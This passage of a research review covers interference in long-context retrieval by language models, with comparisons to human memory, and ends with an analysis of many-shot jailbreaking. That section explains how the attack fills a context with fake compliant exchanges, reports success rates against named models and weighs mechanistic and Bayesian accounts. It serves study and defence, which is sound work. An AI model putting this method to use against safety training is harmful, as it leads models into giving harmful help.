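The softmax calculation can explain this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues identified the heads that attended most to the correct passage. On average, those heads scored hard distractors 5.83 higher than the repeated sentences. Since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, each hard token carries roughly 340 times the weight of an easy one. If a fraction $p$ of the distracting text is hard, its total weight is proportional to

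$$(1-p) + 340p.$$

Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 multiplies this weight by about 35, while raising it further to 1 multiplies the weight by only another 10. The calculation gives all tokens of one kind the same score, so it's only a rough guide.

Gao and colleagues scaled up all of Llama's attention scores by about 11%. On this account, that should have improved accuracy by favouring the correct passage, which scored highest on average. Instead, accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. They think this is because the model had learned to work with unscaled scores, so the test neither confirms the account nor rules it out.

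Gao and colleagues also found evidence that length matters. They started with 131,000 tokens, of which 20% were hard distractors and 80% random passages, and removed only random passages until 27,000 tokens remained. Accuracy improved, and down to 47,000 tokens the gain was about as large as when they started with 80% hard distractors and removed those instead. Removing hard distractors gave a clear additional benefit only when almost none were left. Random passages may also compete a little with the evidence, so the experiment does not completely isolate length. It does show that ordinary text can lower accuracy in question answering, even though neutral text barely lowered it for most of Liu's models.

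Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept both the number and the length of passages fixed. They gave two small models a 50-word passage with the answer and 19 relevant passages without it, then replaced 15 of the 19 with less relevant ones:

| Share of answers exactly right | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage alone | 52.5% | 51.5% |
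| With 19 relevant distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |
| With 4 relevant and 15 less relevant distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |

The replacement recovered only about a fifth of the loss in Phi-2 and less in Qwen, where the gain could be due to chance. Both models showed clearer gains on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers. The rest of the loss can't be attributed to length, because four relevant distractors remained and a few can cause most of the loss. With 80-word passages, the replacement did not change Qwen's share of exact answers.

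Distractors can cause errors even when they are about a different person or thing. Ghaffari and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 about fictional characters, using 300 records that totalled about 20,000 tokens. Both models answered every question correctly when the other records concerned unrelated objects or different kinds of facts. When every record had the same wording but named a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Records about characters with the same surname caused fewer errors, with accuracies of 100% for Claude and 98% for GPT-4.1. It is uncertain which distractors cause the most errors, because Claude's drop comes from four errors in 36 answers and more than a third of all calls to Claude failed.

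### Scores on very long inputs

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) is a common test of retrieval among similar items. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a long synthetic conversation that contains the same request several times, where the model has to return the response to one particular instance. The harder version has eight instances, so seven other responses compete with the right one. The question still has a definite answer because the order of the responses determines which is correct.

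Scores rose quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collected results from March for inputs of up to a million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model in September, added two more:

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | not listed | 24.5% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.4 | not listed | 36.6% |
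| Claude Opus 4.6 | not listed | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

AnotherWrapper's public leaderboard *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)* (2026) lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 98.5% in the shorter range. OpenAI listed no long-context scores for the newer Claude and Gemini models, so the table is not a ranking of the companies.

The strongest models can therefore pick out one of eight similar items almost perfectly from several hundred thousand tokens, so the failures of small models at 32,000 tokens do not reflect a fixed limit on transformers. The scores don't show how the newer models succeed. They may use more selective attention, written reasoning about the order of the requests, or both. MRCR tests only whether a model can find and reproduce earlier text, so a near-perfect score doesn't rule out the losses in reasoning that Du and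 colleagues found.

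## Do language models suffer interference as people do?

When several items match the same cue, both language models and people sometimes retrieve the wrong one. This similarity helps predict which text will compete with the evidence, but it is a poor guide to whether a model will retrieve older or newer text, or to how much competing text it can handle.

### Attention beside cue-based retrieval

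Most of the terms in the two accounts pair up:

| Cue-based retrieval in people | An attention head |
|---|---|
| Cues from the current word | Query |
| Features of a stored item | Key |
| Activation from matching cues | Score |
| Probability of retrieving an item | Attention share |
| The one item retrieved | Weighted average of all the values |

Some of the arithmetic matches too. If the noise in the human retrieval race followed a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, the probability that item $i$ wins would be exactly a softmax,

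$$P(i) = \frac{e^{A_i/s}}{\sum_k e^{A_k/s}},$$

where $s$ sets the amount of noise. Crowding a cue also has a similar effect. If $k$ items match a single cue equally well, Lewis and Vasishth's equations multiply the retrieval time by $k$, and an attention head gives each item $1/k$ of its attention.

The accounts differ in the last row of the table, because a person retrieves one item while a head blends everything it attends to. Timkey and Linzen (2023) point out in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* that Lewis and Vasishth allow one or two retrievals per word, whereas the smallest version of GPT-2, with 144 heads, would carry out 144 at once. A transformer also keeps a vector for every token in its context, whereas human memories decay. Psychologists usually choose the cues in their models, such as "subject" or "plural", by hand, while a language model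 learns its own from predicting text.

### Agreement attraction

Attention has no retrieval time, so researchers usually compare reading speed with surprisal, which is the loss on a single word, measured in bits. If "are" has a lower surprisal after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The key to the cabinet", the model shows agreement attraction.

*Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (Ryu and Lewis, 2021) found this pattern in GPT-2 for both verbs and reflexives. It also found attention heads that specialised in linking verbs to subjects, and one of these heads spread its attention between nouns much as cue-based retrieval would predict. In an earlier study, *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects* (Arehalli and Linzen, 2020), recurrent networks reproduced the key human result in only three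 of six experiments.

Picking out a few heads from 144 leaves room for choosing the ones that fit. Timkey and Linzen therefore built a recurrent model with a single attention head, which makes one retrieval per word. They tested it on sentences about a drawer with a handle or a knife, which in the original experiment people had judged for plausibility. To predict how often people would notice that a verb did not suit its subject, they used the subject's share of the attention given to the two nouns:

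$$\frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{distractor}}}$$

A distractor lowered this ratio if it matched the verb in number or in meaning. When it matched in both, the two effects added up, as they had in people. No one had specified which features the model should use as cues.

The sizes of the effects matched the human results less well. Without a matching distractor, people rejected the verb 75% to 90% of the time, but the subject's share was only 0.53 to 0.56. That share also fell more when the distractor matched in number than when it matched in meaning, whereas people showed no such difference. Timkey and Linzen re-examined the GPT-2 heads that Ryu and Lewis had identified and found one that responded only to number and another only to meaning. Looking at a single head can therefore give a misleading picture of interference in the whole model.

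A wider test casts more doubt on the likeness between people and language models. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compared 11 transformers, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, against reading times from Wagers and colleagues. The sentences varied in whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the verb agreed with it, and whether the other noun differed from the subject in number. The reading times showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was ungrammatical.

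In sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed", all 11 models showed the same attraction effect as people. A plural distractor such as "posters" cut the verb's surprisal by an average of 2.4 bits, making the verb about five times as probable. Nine models also showed attraction when the subject was plural and the verb singular. Readers had not shown it in that case, although two studies of speech have found it.

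The other construction was a relative clause, as in "The marines who the officer want to promote". Most models again showed the basic effect, but none reproduced the full human pattern. In grammatical sentences with a plural subject, surprisal fell in 10 of the 11 models, whereas cue-based retrieval predicts a slowdown. The models also disagreed, so the mismatch can't be due to one model's training.

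Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest several reasons. The verbs in the relative clauses were harder to predict. When grammatical, they averaged 11.2 bits of surprisal, compared with 5.5 in the simpler sentences. Transformers may also show attraction because their training text contains people's agreement errors. In that case, a model could reproduce the errors without sharing the memory process behind them.

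### Reading times

Surprisal measures the prediction, not the retrieval. Ryu and Lewis proposed a more direct measure, attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many tokens. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, used a version that runs from 0 to 1:

$$-\frac{1}{\log_2 n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log_2 a_j$$

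Here $n$ is the number of preceding tokens, and their attention shares $a_j$ are rescaled to sum to 1. With four preceding tokens, equal shares give an entropy of 1. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.12.

Yoshida and colleagues compared this measure with the reading times of 180 people on ten stories. After controlling for surprisal, word length and word frequency, they found that each standard deviation of extra entropy in an ordinary transformer was associated with about 1.8 milliseconds of extra reading time, compared with an average reading time of 335 milliseconds. The effect was 2.9 milliseconds for a transformer that treats each completed phrase as a single item. Entropy from each transformer explained some variation that entropy from the other didn't. More spread-out attention is therefore associated with slightly slower reading, and readers search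 more than a plain sequence of tokens.

If human memory limits explain the remaining gap, adding such limits to a transformer should bring it closer to people. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static and Linear*, tried this with small models, two sizes trained on each of three bodies of text. Some of the limits weakened attention with distance or cut it off after two, three or five tokens per layer. Others weakened it according to the intervening text, which is closer to interference. None fit six sets of reading times significantly better than ordinary attention did, and the cut-offs made the fit significantly worse. Limits based on the intervening text ranked first in five of the six settings, which is only weak evidence that interference matters more than distance.

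### Induction heads and free recall

Another comparison starts from free recall, in which people study a list of words and then name them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall one of its neighbours in the list next, more often the following word than the preceding one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, a standard account of this tendency.

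In CMR, each word enters memory together with a mental state that drifts as the list goes on:

$$t_i = \rho\, t_{i-1} + \beta\, t_i^{\text{in}}$$

The state $t_i$ blends the previous state with input from the current word. The drift rate $\beta$ controls how fast the state changes, and $\rho$ keeps its length at 1. With $\beta$ at 0.7 and unrelated words, $\rho$ is about 0.71, so each state has a similarity of 0.71 to the state one word earlier and 0.51 to the state two words earlier. Recalling a word brings back the state that went with it, which then cues words studied nearby. The forward preference arises because a word leaves a trace only in the states that come after it.

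Induction heads can use a similar two-step search. In the circuit described earlier, the first head marks each position with the token before it. In another version, the first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the second head attends to the position after it. Li and colleagues showed that CMR's equations have the structure of this second version, with the drifting state in place of position.

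They also fitted CMR to attention scores in 12 language models. For the strongest induction heads, the average squared error was 0.05 to 0.12, depending on how many heads they included, compared with about 1 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable settings. The best-fitting drift rates fell within the range found in people.

But Li and colleagues fitted the attention scores before the softmax, and the softmax exaggerates the differences between scores. That may be why the models' actual predictions in the tests by Bajaj and colleagues were more one-sided than human recall. Removing the most CMR-like 10% of heads weakened in-context learning more than removing random heads in most of the models tested. The test used Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which mostly reflects copying. The result also doesn't show that the human-like part of the attention pattern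 helped, because these heads may have other useful properties.

### Old values that won't go away

Sentences and word lists contain few competitors. Wang and Sun (*Unable to Forget*, 2025) adapted a test of proactive interference that can contain thousands of competitors. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, and updates to different keys were shuffled together. The model then had to report the last value of every key.

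Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 100 to 200 updates lowered accuracy about as much as going from 5 to 10. At 400 updates, the largest models still answered many questions correctly, but accuracy had dropped to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models. At first, most wrong answers were values from just before the last one. With more updates, models returned much older values and eventually some that had never appeared. The straight-line decline depended on the updates being shuffled. When they came in strict sequence, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a threshold that varied by model and then collapsed.

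To rule out input length as the cause, Wang and Sun kept the whole stream fixed and changed only how many keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two keys to under 5% with 46, so input length alone can't explain the failures. But the test doesn't isolate interference from old values, because each key had the same number of old values regardless of how many keys the model had to report. Reporting more keys also required a longer answer.

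For people, Wang and Sun cite a 2009 study by Oberauer and Vockenberg in which accuracy levelled off as old values accumulated. Oberauer and Vockenberg attribute this to people detaching the old value from its key before storing the new one. Wang and Sun did not test people, so their comparison between people and models rests on two different tasks, and nobody knows how a person would cope with 46 keys and 400 updates.

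The models' structure still gives a reason to expect a difference between models and people. In the models tested, each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the vector at an old value is complete before the update arrives and can't be marked as outdated afterward. The model has to work out, when it answers, which value is current. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) makes the related point that standard attention includes every stored entry and has no separate means of suppressing some of them.

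People can deliberately set aside material when an experimenter asks them to, but telling the models to forget had little effect. When Wang and Sun inserted an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key, accuracy at 100 updates rose by less than 10 percentage points, and in GPT-4.1 mini it fell. Errors clustered around the instruction because models often returned a value from just before it. A made-up exchange in which the assistant seemed to have already answered a question about the earlier updates helped more. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had done at 30 to 45 without it. Changing the apparent structure of the conversation evidently had more effect than a plain instruction.

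### Older items against newer ones

In human experiments with paired items, newer pairs usually disrupt memory for older ones more than the reverse. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested whether this also holds for 39 language models. They used 46 categories with up to 300 values each, and asked for either the first or the latest value of each category from the same input.

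With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for first values and 3% for latest ones. Chattaraj and Raj also gave each model a score for each question, equal to the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values, by 69.5 points on average, though the gap varied a great deal:

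| Model | Score for first values | Score for latest values |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |

The two questions also produced different errors. In about half the failures on first values, the model gave no value. On latest values, 56% of the errors were other values from the right category. Larger models did better on first values, but size didn't predict performance on latest ones.

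Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them. They did not examine the models' internals, and a simpler explanation is possible given their design. The sequence seems to have started with the 46 first values in a block, while the latest values were scattered among the updates. A model could therefore report the first values by copying the opening lines.

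Some of the scores also look unreliable. o1 and GPT-5 have the same score for first values, although o1 got 100% at the highest level and GPT-5 only 38%. Five models from three companies share a score of exactly 162.5, which suggests that the results reflect something in the test as well as memory. The gap between the two questions is too large and consistent to dismiss on these grounds, but it doesn't establish a general preference for older text. As Chattaraj and Raj note, the human order also depends on the task, and long practice with the older material can reverse it.

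### Later models

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) controlled better for length by comparing prompts in which one variable kept changing with equally long prompts in which it didn't. GPT-4o and models with about 70 billion parameters correctly answered every 320-line prompt in which the variable didn't change, but made errors when it had 64 old values. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, 331 of 333 errors were old values of the right variable.

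Wrong answers here were most likely to be the more recent old values, whereas Chattaraj and Raj had found that the earliest ones intruded most when there were few updates. This difference fits the earlier finding that models vary in which of several matches they tend to return. Mentioning an old value again can also make a model more likely to return it. When Guo and colleagues moved a reminder of an old preference closer to the question, Qwen's rate of old-value errors rose from 15% to 37%, even though the text labelled that preference as no longer current. GPT-4o made no such errors with the reminder in either position.

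When models gave an old value, the current one could still be recovered from their activations. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the final-layer vector at the answer position. On old-value errors, it gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% when trained on shuffled labels. The models had therefore stored the current value but failed to select it, which is also how cue-based retrieval theory explains interference in people.

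Guo and colleagues attribute the interference to the combined weight of the old values, which dilute the current value's share of attention as filler does. If the current value scores 2 higher than each old one, it gets 0.51 of the attention given to all the values when there are seven old values, and 0.10 when there are 63. Dilution can't be the full explanation, because each of 63 different old values would get only 0.014, and the current one would still be the most likely answer. A model that always picks the most likely token goes wrong only if some old value overtakes the current one. More old values make that likelier, as more distractors did in the calculation by Ghaffari and colleagues, and as more runners would in the human retrieval race.

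When Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones in selected heads, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 89%. In Qwen2.5-14B, a fixed adjustment barely helped, raising accuracy from 40.5% to 41.7%. The method needs a program to identify the current value first, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause than as a remedy.

Written reasoning seems to remove much of the problem in simple cases, although Wang and Sun had found in May 2025 that it rarely helped. With 256 old values, GPT-4o still gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts after brief reasoning, but GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. A steady decline in accuracy towards zero is therefore not a fixed property of transformers, contrary to what Wang and Sun had proposed.

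Language models still struggle with complex histories. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked models what a given slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and the output limit cut off nine of its other answers. Both models got all 40 right when they saw only the final state. Comparing these errors to human interference can be misleading, because the log never directly states what the slot now holds. The model has to work it out from a long chain of moves, and one mistake would give a wrong answer even if the model had retrieved every move correctly.

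## Why does many-shot jailbreaking grow stronger with more examples?

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a model's context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a new harmful request for the model to answer. A model that refuses this request when it appears alone may comply after enough examples. The extra examples help the attacker, even though extra items in a context usually make it harder for a model to retrieve the right one.

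### The original study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tested the attack on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The tests used requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and harmless questions that followed examples of an assistant insulting the user. With about 128 examples, all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about eight examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

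Requests for harmful help took more examples. These are the attack success rates against Claude 2.0:

| Examples | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

An earlier version of the paper, *Many Shot Jailbreaking* (2024), also reports a test on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of jailbreaks. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of the requests, compared with 2% for the best attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on that model.

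The table makes the attack look as if it switches on somewhere between 8 and 32 examples. But a harmful answer can become much more likely and still be too rare to appear in a few hundred samples. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the loss on specific harmful answers, which shows changes even when the attack almost never succeeds. With $n$ examples, the average loss followed a power law:

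$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

$C$ sets the starting level, $K$ is the loss that would remain after unlimited examples, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls. If $K$ is zero, doubling the number of examples multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha}$, and the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

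The evidence for this law is strongest on the personality questions, where the answers are single words and the loss fell by several factors of ten. For harmful requests, the loss covers a whole written answer and fell by at most about a third between 1 and 64 examples, a range so small that many different curves would look straight over it.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia and common-sense reasoning. They took this as evidence that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. The inference is reasonable, but different mechanisms can produce the same curve.

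Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, which means they learned the harmful behaviour from fewer examples. This may not hold for every task, because in an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, an exponent that did not depend on model size fit the results on two harmless benchmarks.

The examples also have to be varied if they don't cover the topic of the final request. When that request was about deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception itself. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the attack still grew stronger with more examples.

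### Later models

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on HarmBench requests. With 32 examples, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is similar to Claude 2.0's rates in the table. But more examples seem to add less in newer large models. With 256 examples, the success rate was 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3. The comparison with the table is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges.

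The small open models were more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues report that attacks with 32 examples succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. These numbers are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's 32-example rate as 22.0% and describes 63.5% as Llama's peak at 64 examples. GPT-4o was much less vulnerable to the many-shot attack than to attacks that escalate or adapt over several turns, which succeeded between 46% and 100% of the time.

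*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (Zhang, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models that accept both text and images. With 12 text examples, the success rate rose from 10.8% to 46.9% in GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% in Gemini 3.5. But the researchers had altered the examples to make them more effective, so these results don't show how well ordinary examples would work. Neither study tested unaltered examples on models this recent.

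### A toy model with one attention head

*Many Shot Jailbreaking* derives a power law from a toy model in which a single attention head collects information from all the examples. The head divides its attention between $n$ examples, which all have the same score, and a start token, which marks the beginning of the context. If the start token gets $c$ times as much attention as one example, the shares are

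$$a_{\text{start}} = \frac{c}{n+c}, \qquad a_{\text{examples}} = \frac{n}{n+c}.$$

If $c$ is 100, 5 examples together receive about 5% of the attention, 100 receive 50%, and 256 receive 72%. The total share rises with $n$ even though each example's share falls.

The head's output is then

$$h_n = \frac{c}{n+c}\,v_0 + \frac{n}{n+c}\,\bar{v}_n,$$

where $v_0$ is the value at the start token and $\bar{v}_n$ is the average value of the examples. With unlimited examples, the output would settle at $v$, the average over all the examples the attacker could have used. The exponent depends on how quickly the output approaches this limit.

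If every example is identical, each has the value $v$, and only the start token keeps the output away from its limit:

$$h_n - v = \frac{c}{n+c}\,(v_0 - v)$$

Once $n$ is much larger than $c$, doubling the number of examples roughly halves this gap, which gives an exponent of 1, but with fewer examples the gap shrinks more slowly. On logarithmic axes, the steepness of the curve is $n/(n+c)$, the same as the examples' share of attention. If $c$ is 100, the steepness is 0.05 at 5 examples and 0.72 at 256. The toy model therefore produces a true power law only when the examples far outweigh the start token.

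Varied examples add a second source of error. In a list such as "banana: yellow, grass: green, blood: red", each item carries both the shared task of naming a colour and its own particular colour. As the head averages over a longer list, the individual colours cancel out and the shared task remains. The average of $n$ independent deviations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this error takes four times as many examples. The error shrinks more slowly than the start token's share, so it eventually accounts for most of the gap and gives an exponent of 1/2.

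The last step is to treat the rest of the model as a smooth function that turns the head's output into a probability of complying. When the output is close to its limit, a small difference between the two shifts this probability by a roughly proportional amount. The loss therefore approaches its limit at the same rate as the output, provided the limiting probability isn't zero.

The published version by Anil and colleagues revises the result for varied examples. The exponent of 1/2 describes how far a single prompt may be from the limit. Across many random prompts, some deviations raise the probability of complying and others lower it, so they cancel in the average. The remaining difference depends on the squared deviation, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The average therefore has an exponent of 1 for varied examples too, and this exponent applies to the measured losses because they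 are averages over many prompts.

Both versions rest on strong assumptions:

- One head carries everything that the examples contribute.
- That head scores all examples equally, and the scores don't change as the context grows.
- The examples are independent random draws, and earlier ones don't affect how the model represents later ones.
- There are enough examples for the head's output to be near its limit, and the rest of the model responds smoothly.

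A real transformer has many heads, and its later examples can draw on earlier ones. The toy model also predicts the same exponent for every model, whereas the measured exponents grew with model size. The toy model could still produce that pattern if larger models had a smaller $c$, since they would then reach the steep part of the curve sooner. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to later work.

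The equations still suggest why extra items can harm retrieval but help this attack. The head adds up values in proportion to their softmax attention shares, so items that agree combine their shares instead of competing. If $c$ is 100 and 256 examples all support compliance, compliance receives a combined share of 72%. If the 256 items instead give different values for the same key, each value receives about 0.3%. This is an inference from the equations, and Anil and colleagues did not test it.

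A result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They gave GPT-5.4 eight text examples and varied how many were harmful. The attack succeeded 12.2% of the time with two harmful and six harmless examples, about the same as with no examples, and 35.7% of the time when all eight were harmful.

### Copying

The simplest explanation for many-shot jailbreaking is that the model copies compliant answers from its context, where each harmful request is followed by one. An induction head that matches the new request with the earlier ones could attend to the start of their answers and make a similar opening more likely. More examples would give the head more matching positions that promote the same opening.

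Some results fit this account. In the HarmBench test from *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, examples from the same category as the final request worked somewhat better, especially when the prompt contained few examples. An attention head that attends to similar requests would produce this pattern.

But copying individual tokens can't explain the results on personality questions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025), "Yes" matches the trait for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A head that promoted whichever answers had appeared earlier would favour both about equally, but the models gave the matching answer almost every time. They must have used the meaning of the statements, as the false induction heads in GPT-J used the class of an item.

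The failure of examples about discrimination to elicit an answer about deception is harder to interpret. If the attack only needed a compliant opening to copy, these examples should have supplied one. But the requests might have been too different for an attention head that matches them by meaning. Copying could still explain the result, but only if it depends on meaning, which would make it close to inferring a task.

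### Inferring the kind of dialogue

The examples may instead change what kind of dialogue the model treats itself as continuing. Zhang and colleagues describe this as Bayesian inference between a harmful mode $h$, in which the assistant complies, and a safe mode $s$, in which it refuses. Each example $d_i$ shifts the odds according to how much better one mode predicts it than the other, given the examples before it:

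$$\log\frac{P(h \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(s \mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \log\frac{P(h)}{P(s)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(d_i \mid h, d_{<i})}{P(d_i \mid s, d_{<i})}$$

Suppose that the odds of the harmful mode start at 1 to 1,000, and that each example adds 0.1 to their natural logarithm. The probability of this mode is then 2% after 30 examples, 50% after 69 and 98% after 110. If safety training makes the starting odds ten times lower, the attacker needs only 23 more examples to reach the same probability.

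This account explains why harmless examples weaken the attack, since they are evidence for the safe mode. It can also explain why varied examples strengthen it. Examples about discrimination fit an assistant that is prejudiced but otherwise refuses harmful requests, whereas examples on many topics suggest one that complies with anything. In Zhang and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4, attacks with eight text examples from a single category succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 42% when the examples came from eight categories. They added a penalty for similar examples to the equation to capture this effect, so the result is only weak support for the equation itself.

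Some evidence suggests that models infer from the examples who is speaking. Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels with arbitrary words in ordinary conversations. Over the first few exchanges, the model's internal vectors for these words moved towards its vectors for the roles they represented. In the attack itself, changing the labels shifted the loss up or down but hardly changed how fast it fell as examples were added.

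Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used the Bayesian account to study safety training. They fitted a formula with separate terms for a behaviour's initial probability and for how well the model can carry it out. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had a lower initial probability of harmful behaviour than the base version, but with enough examples the behaviour became dominant in both. The researchers concluded that this training had made the behaviour less likely at first but no harder to bring back with examples.

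Their experiments with small models suggest that this depends on the training method. A small amount of training on only wanted outputs mainly changed the initial probabilities. A method that also penalised unwanted outputs changed more of what the model had learned about each task, including the wanted task.

Across seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve. The Bayesian formula was better at predicting later results from the first 5% of the examples, but Arora and colleagues tested this only on small models with synthetic data. These fits don't show that language models learn in a Bayesian way, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that they do.

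The simplest version of the account also conflicts with the power law. If each example adds the same amount of evidence, the loss on the harmful behaviour eventually falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. In the worked example, every ten further examples would divide the loss by about 2.7. Bigelow and colleagues avoid this conflict by letting the total evidence grow in proportion to $n^{1-\alpha}$, so each new example adds less than the one before.

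They tested their version on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples of five personality traits. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. They computed this vector by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average activations on a contrasting set. In their equation, the examples supply evidence and steering changes the starting odds, so the two effects add on a logarithmic scale.

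Steering towards a trait reduced the number of examples needed to bring it out. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. Steering and examples can therefore substitute for each other predictably. This doesn't establish that the examples work by moving activations along the same vector, and the tests used yes-or-no questions rather than harmful requests.

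A Bayesian equation describes the result of a computation without identifying the components that carry it out. Function-vector heads are plausible candidates because they carry task summaries. The toy model is a simplified version of this idea, but it also covers an induction head that repeats a token, so we can't use its power law to tell copying from task summaries.

### Implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues propose that the examples affect the model much as training on them would. They tracked the internal vector at the end of a fixed harmful request in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They plotted it in two dimensions, using the directions along which separate sets of harmful and harmless requests varied most.

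With one example before it, the request lay among the harmful requests. It moved steadily towards the harmless ones with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and lay clearly on their side with 16. This is good evidence that the examples gradually change how the model represents the request. However, the measurements end at 16 examples, while the paper's attack success rates start at 32. Two dimensions may also leave out other important changes.

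The claim about training rests on an approximation. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the model's activations on request $x$ with weights $\theta$, and let $g$ record how fast the average loss on the examples changes with each weight. One small step of training moves the weights against $g$, so that

$$Z(x;\ \theta - \eta g) \approx Z(x;\theta) - \eta J g,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $J$ records how fast the activations change with each weight. Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples in the context move the activations in the same direction as training would.

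The equation does not prove this. It describes how a model's activations change after its weights have taken a training step, but does not show that reading the examples produces the same change. The approximation also ignores terms that matter when the change is large, as it may be when a model switches from refusing to complying. As written, the equation does not explain why more examples have a greater effect. It uses the average loss, so 100 similar examples would move the activations about as far as ten unless the step size grew.

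A second equation in the paper expresses the effect of the context as a change to the weights of an MLP. This change depends on the request that follows, whereas real training produces one set of weights for all requests. The Bayesian account would also predict the drift, because the model's representation of the request should change as it assigns more probability to compliance.

Researchers could test the fine-tuning account directly by training a copy of the model on the same examples, then comparing how training and prompting each change the activations over many requests. A close match in both direction and size, including on unrelated requests, would support the account much better than drift alone.

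### Which experiment would separate the accounts?

These explanations can partly overlap, since attention heads could carry out something close to Bayesian inference, and the result could resemble a small training step. Ablation could show whether the attack depends more on induction heads or on function-vector heads.

The experiment would run the attack with a range of example counts on an intact model and three altered copies. One copy would lose its strongest induction heads, another its strongest function-vector heads, and the third the same number of random heads. The first two would each keep the top heads of the other type, as Yin and Steinhardt did for ordinary tasks. If the attack depends on copying, removing induction heads should flatten the curve of loss against number of examples much more than removing function-vector heads does. If it depends on task summaries, the reverse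 should happen.

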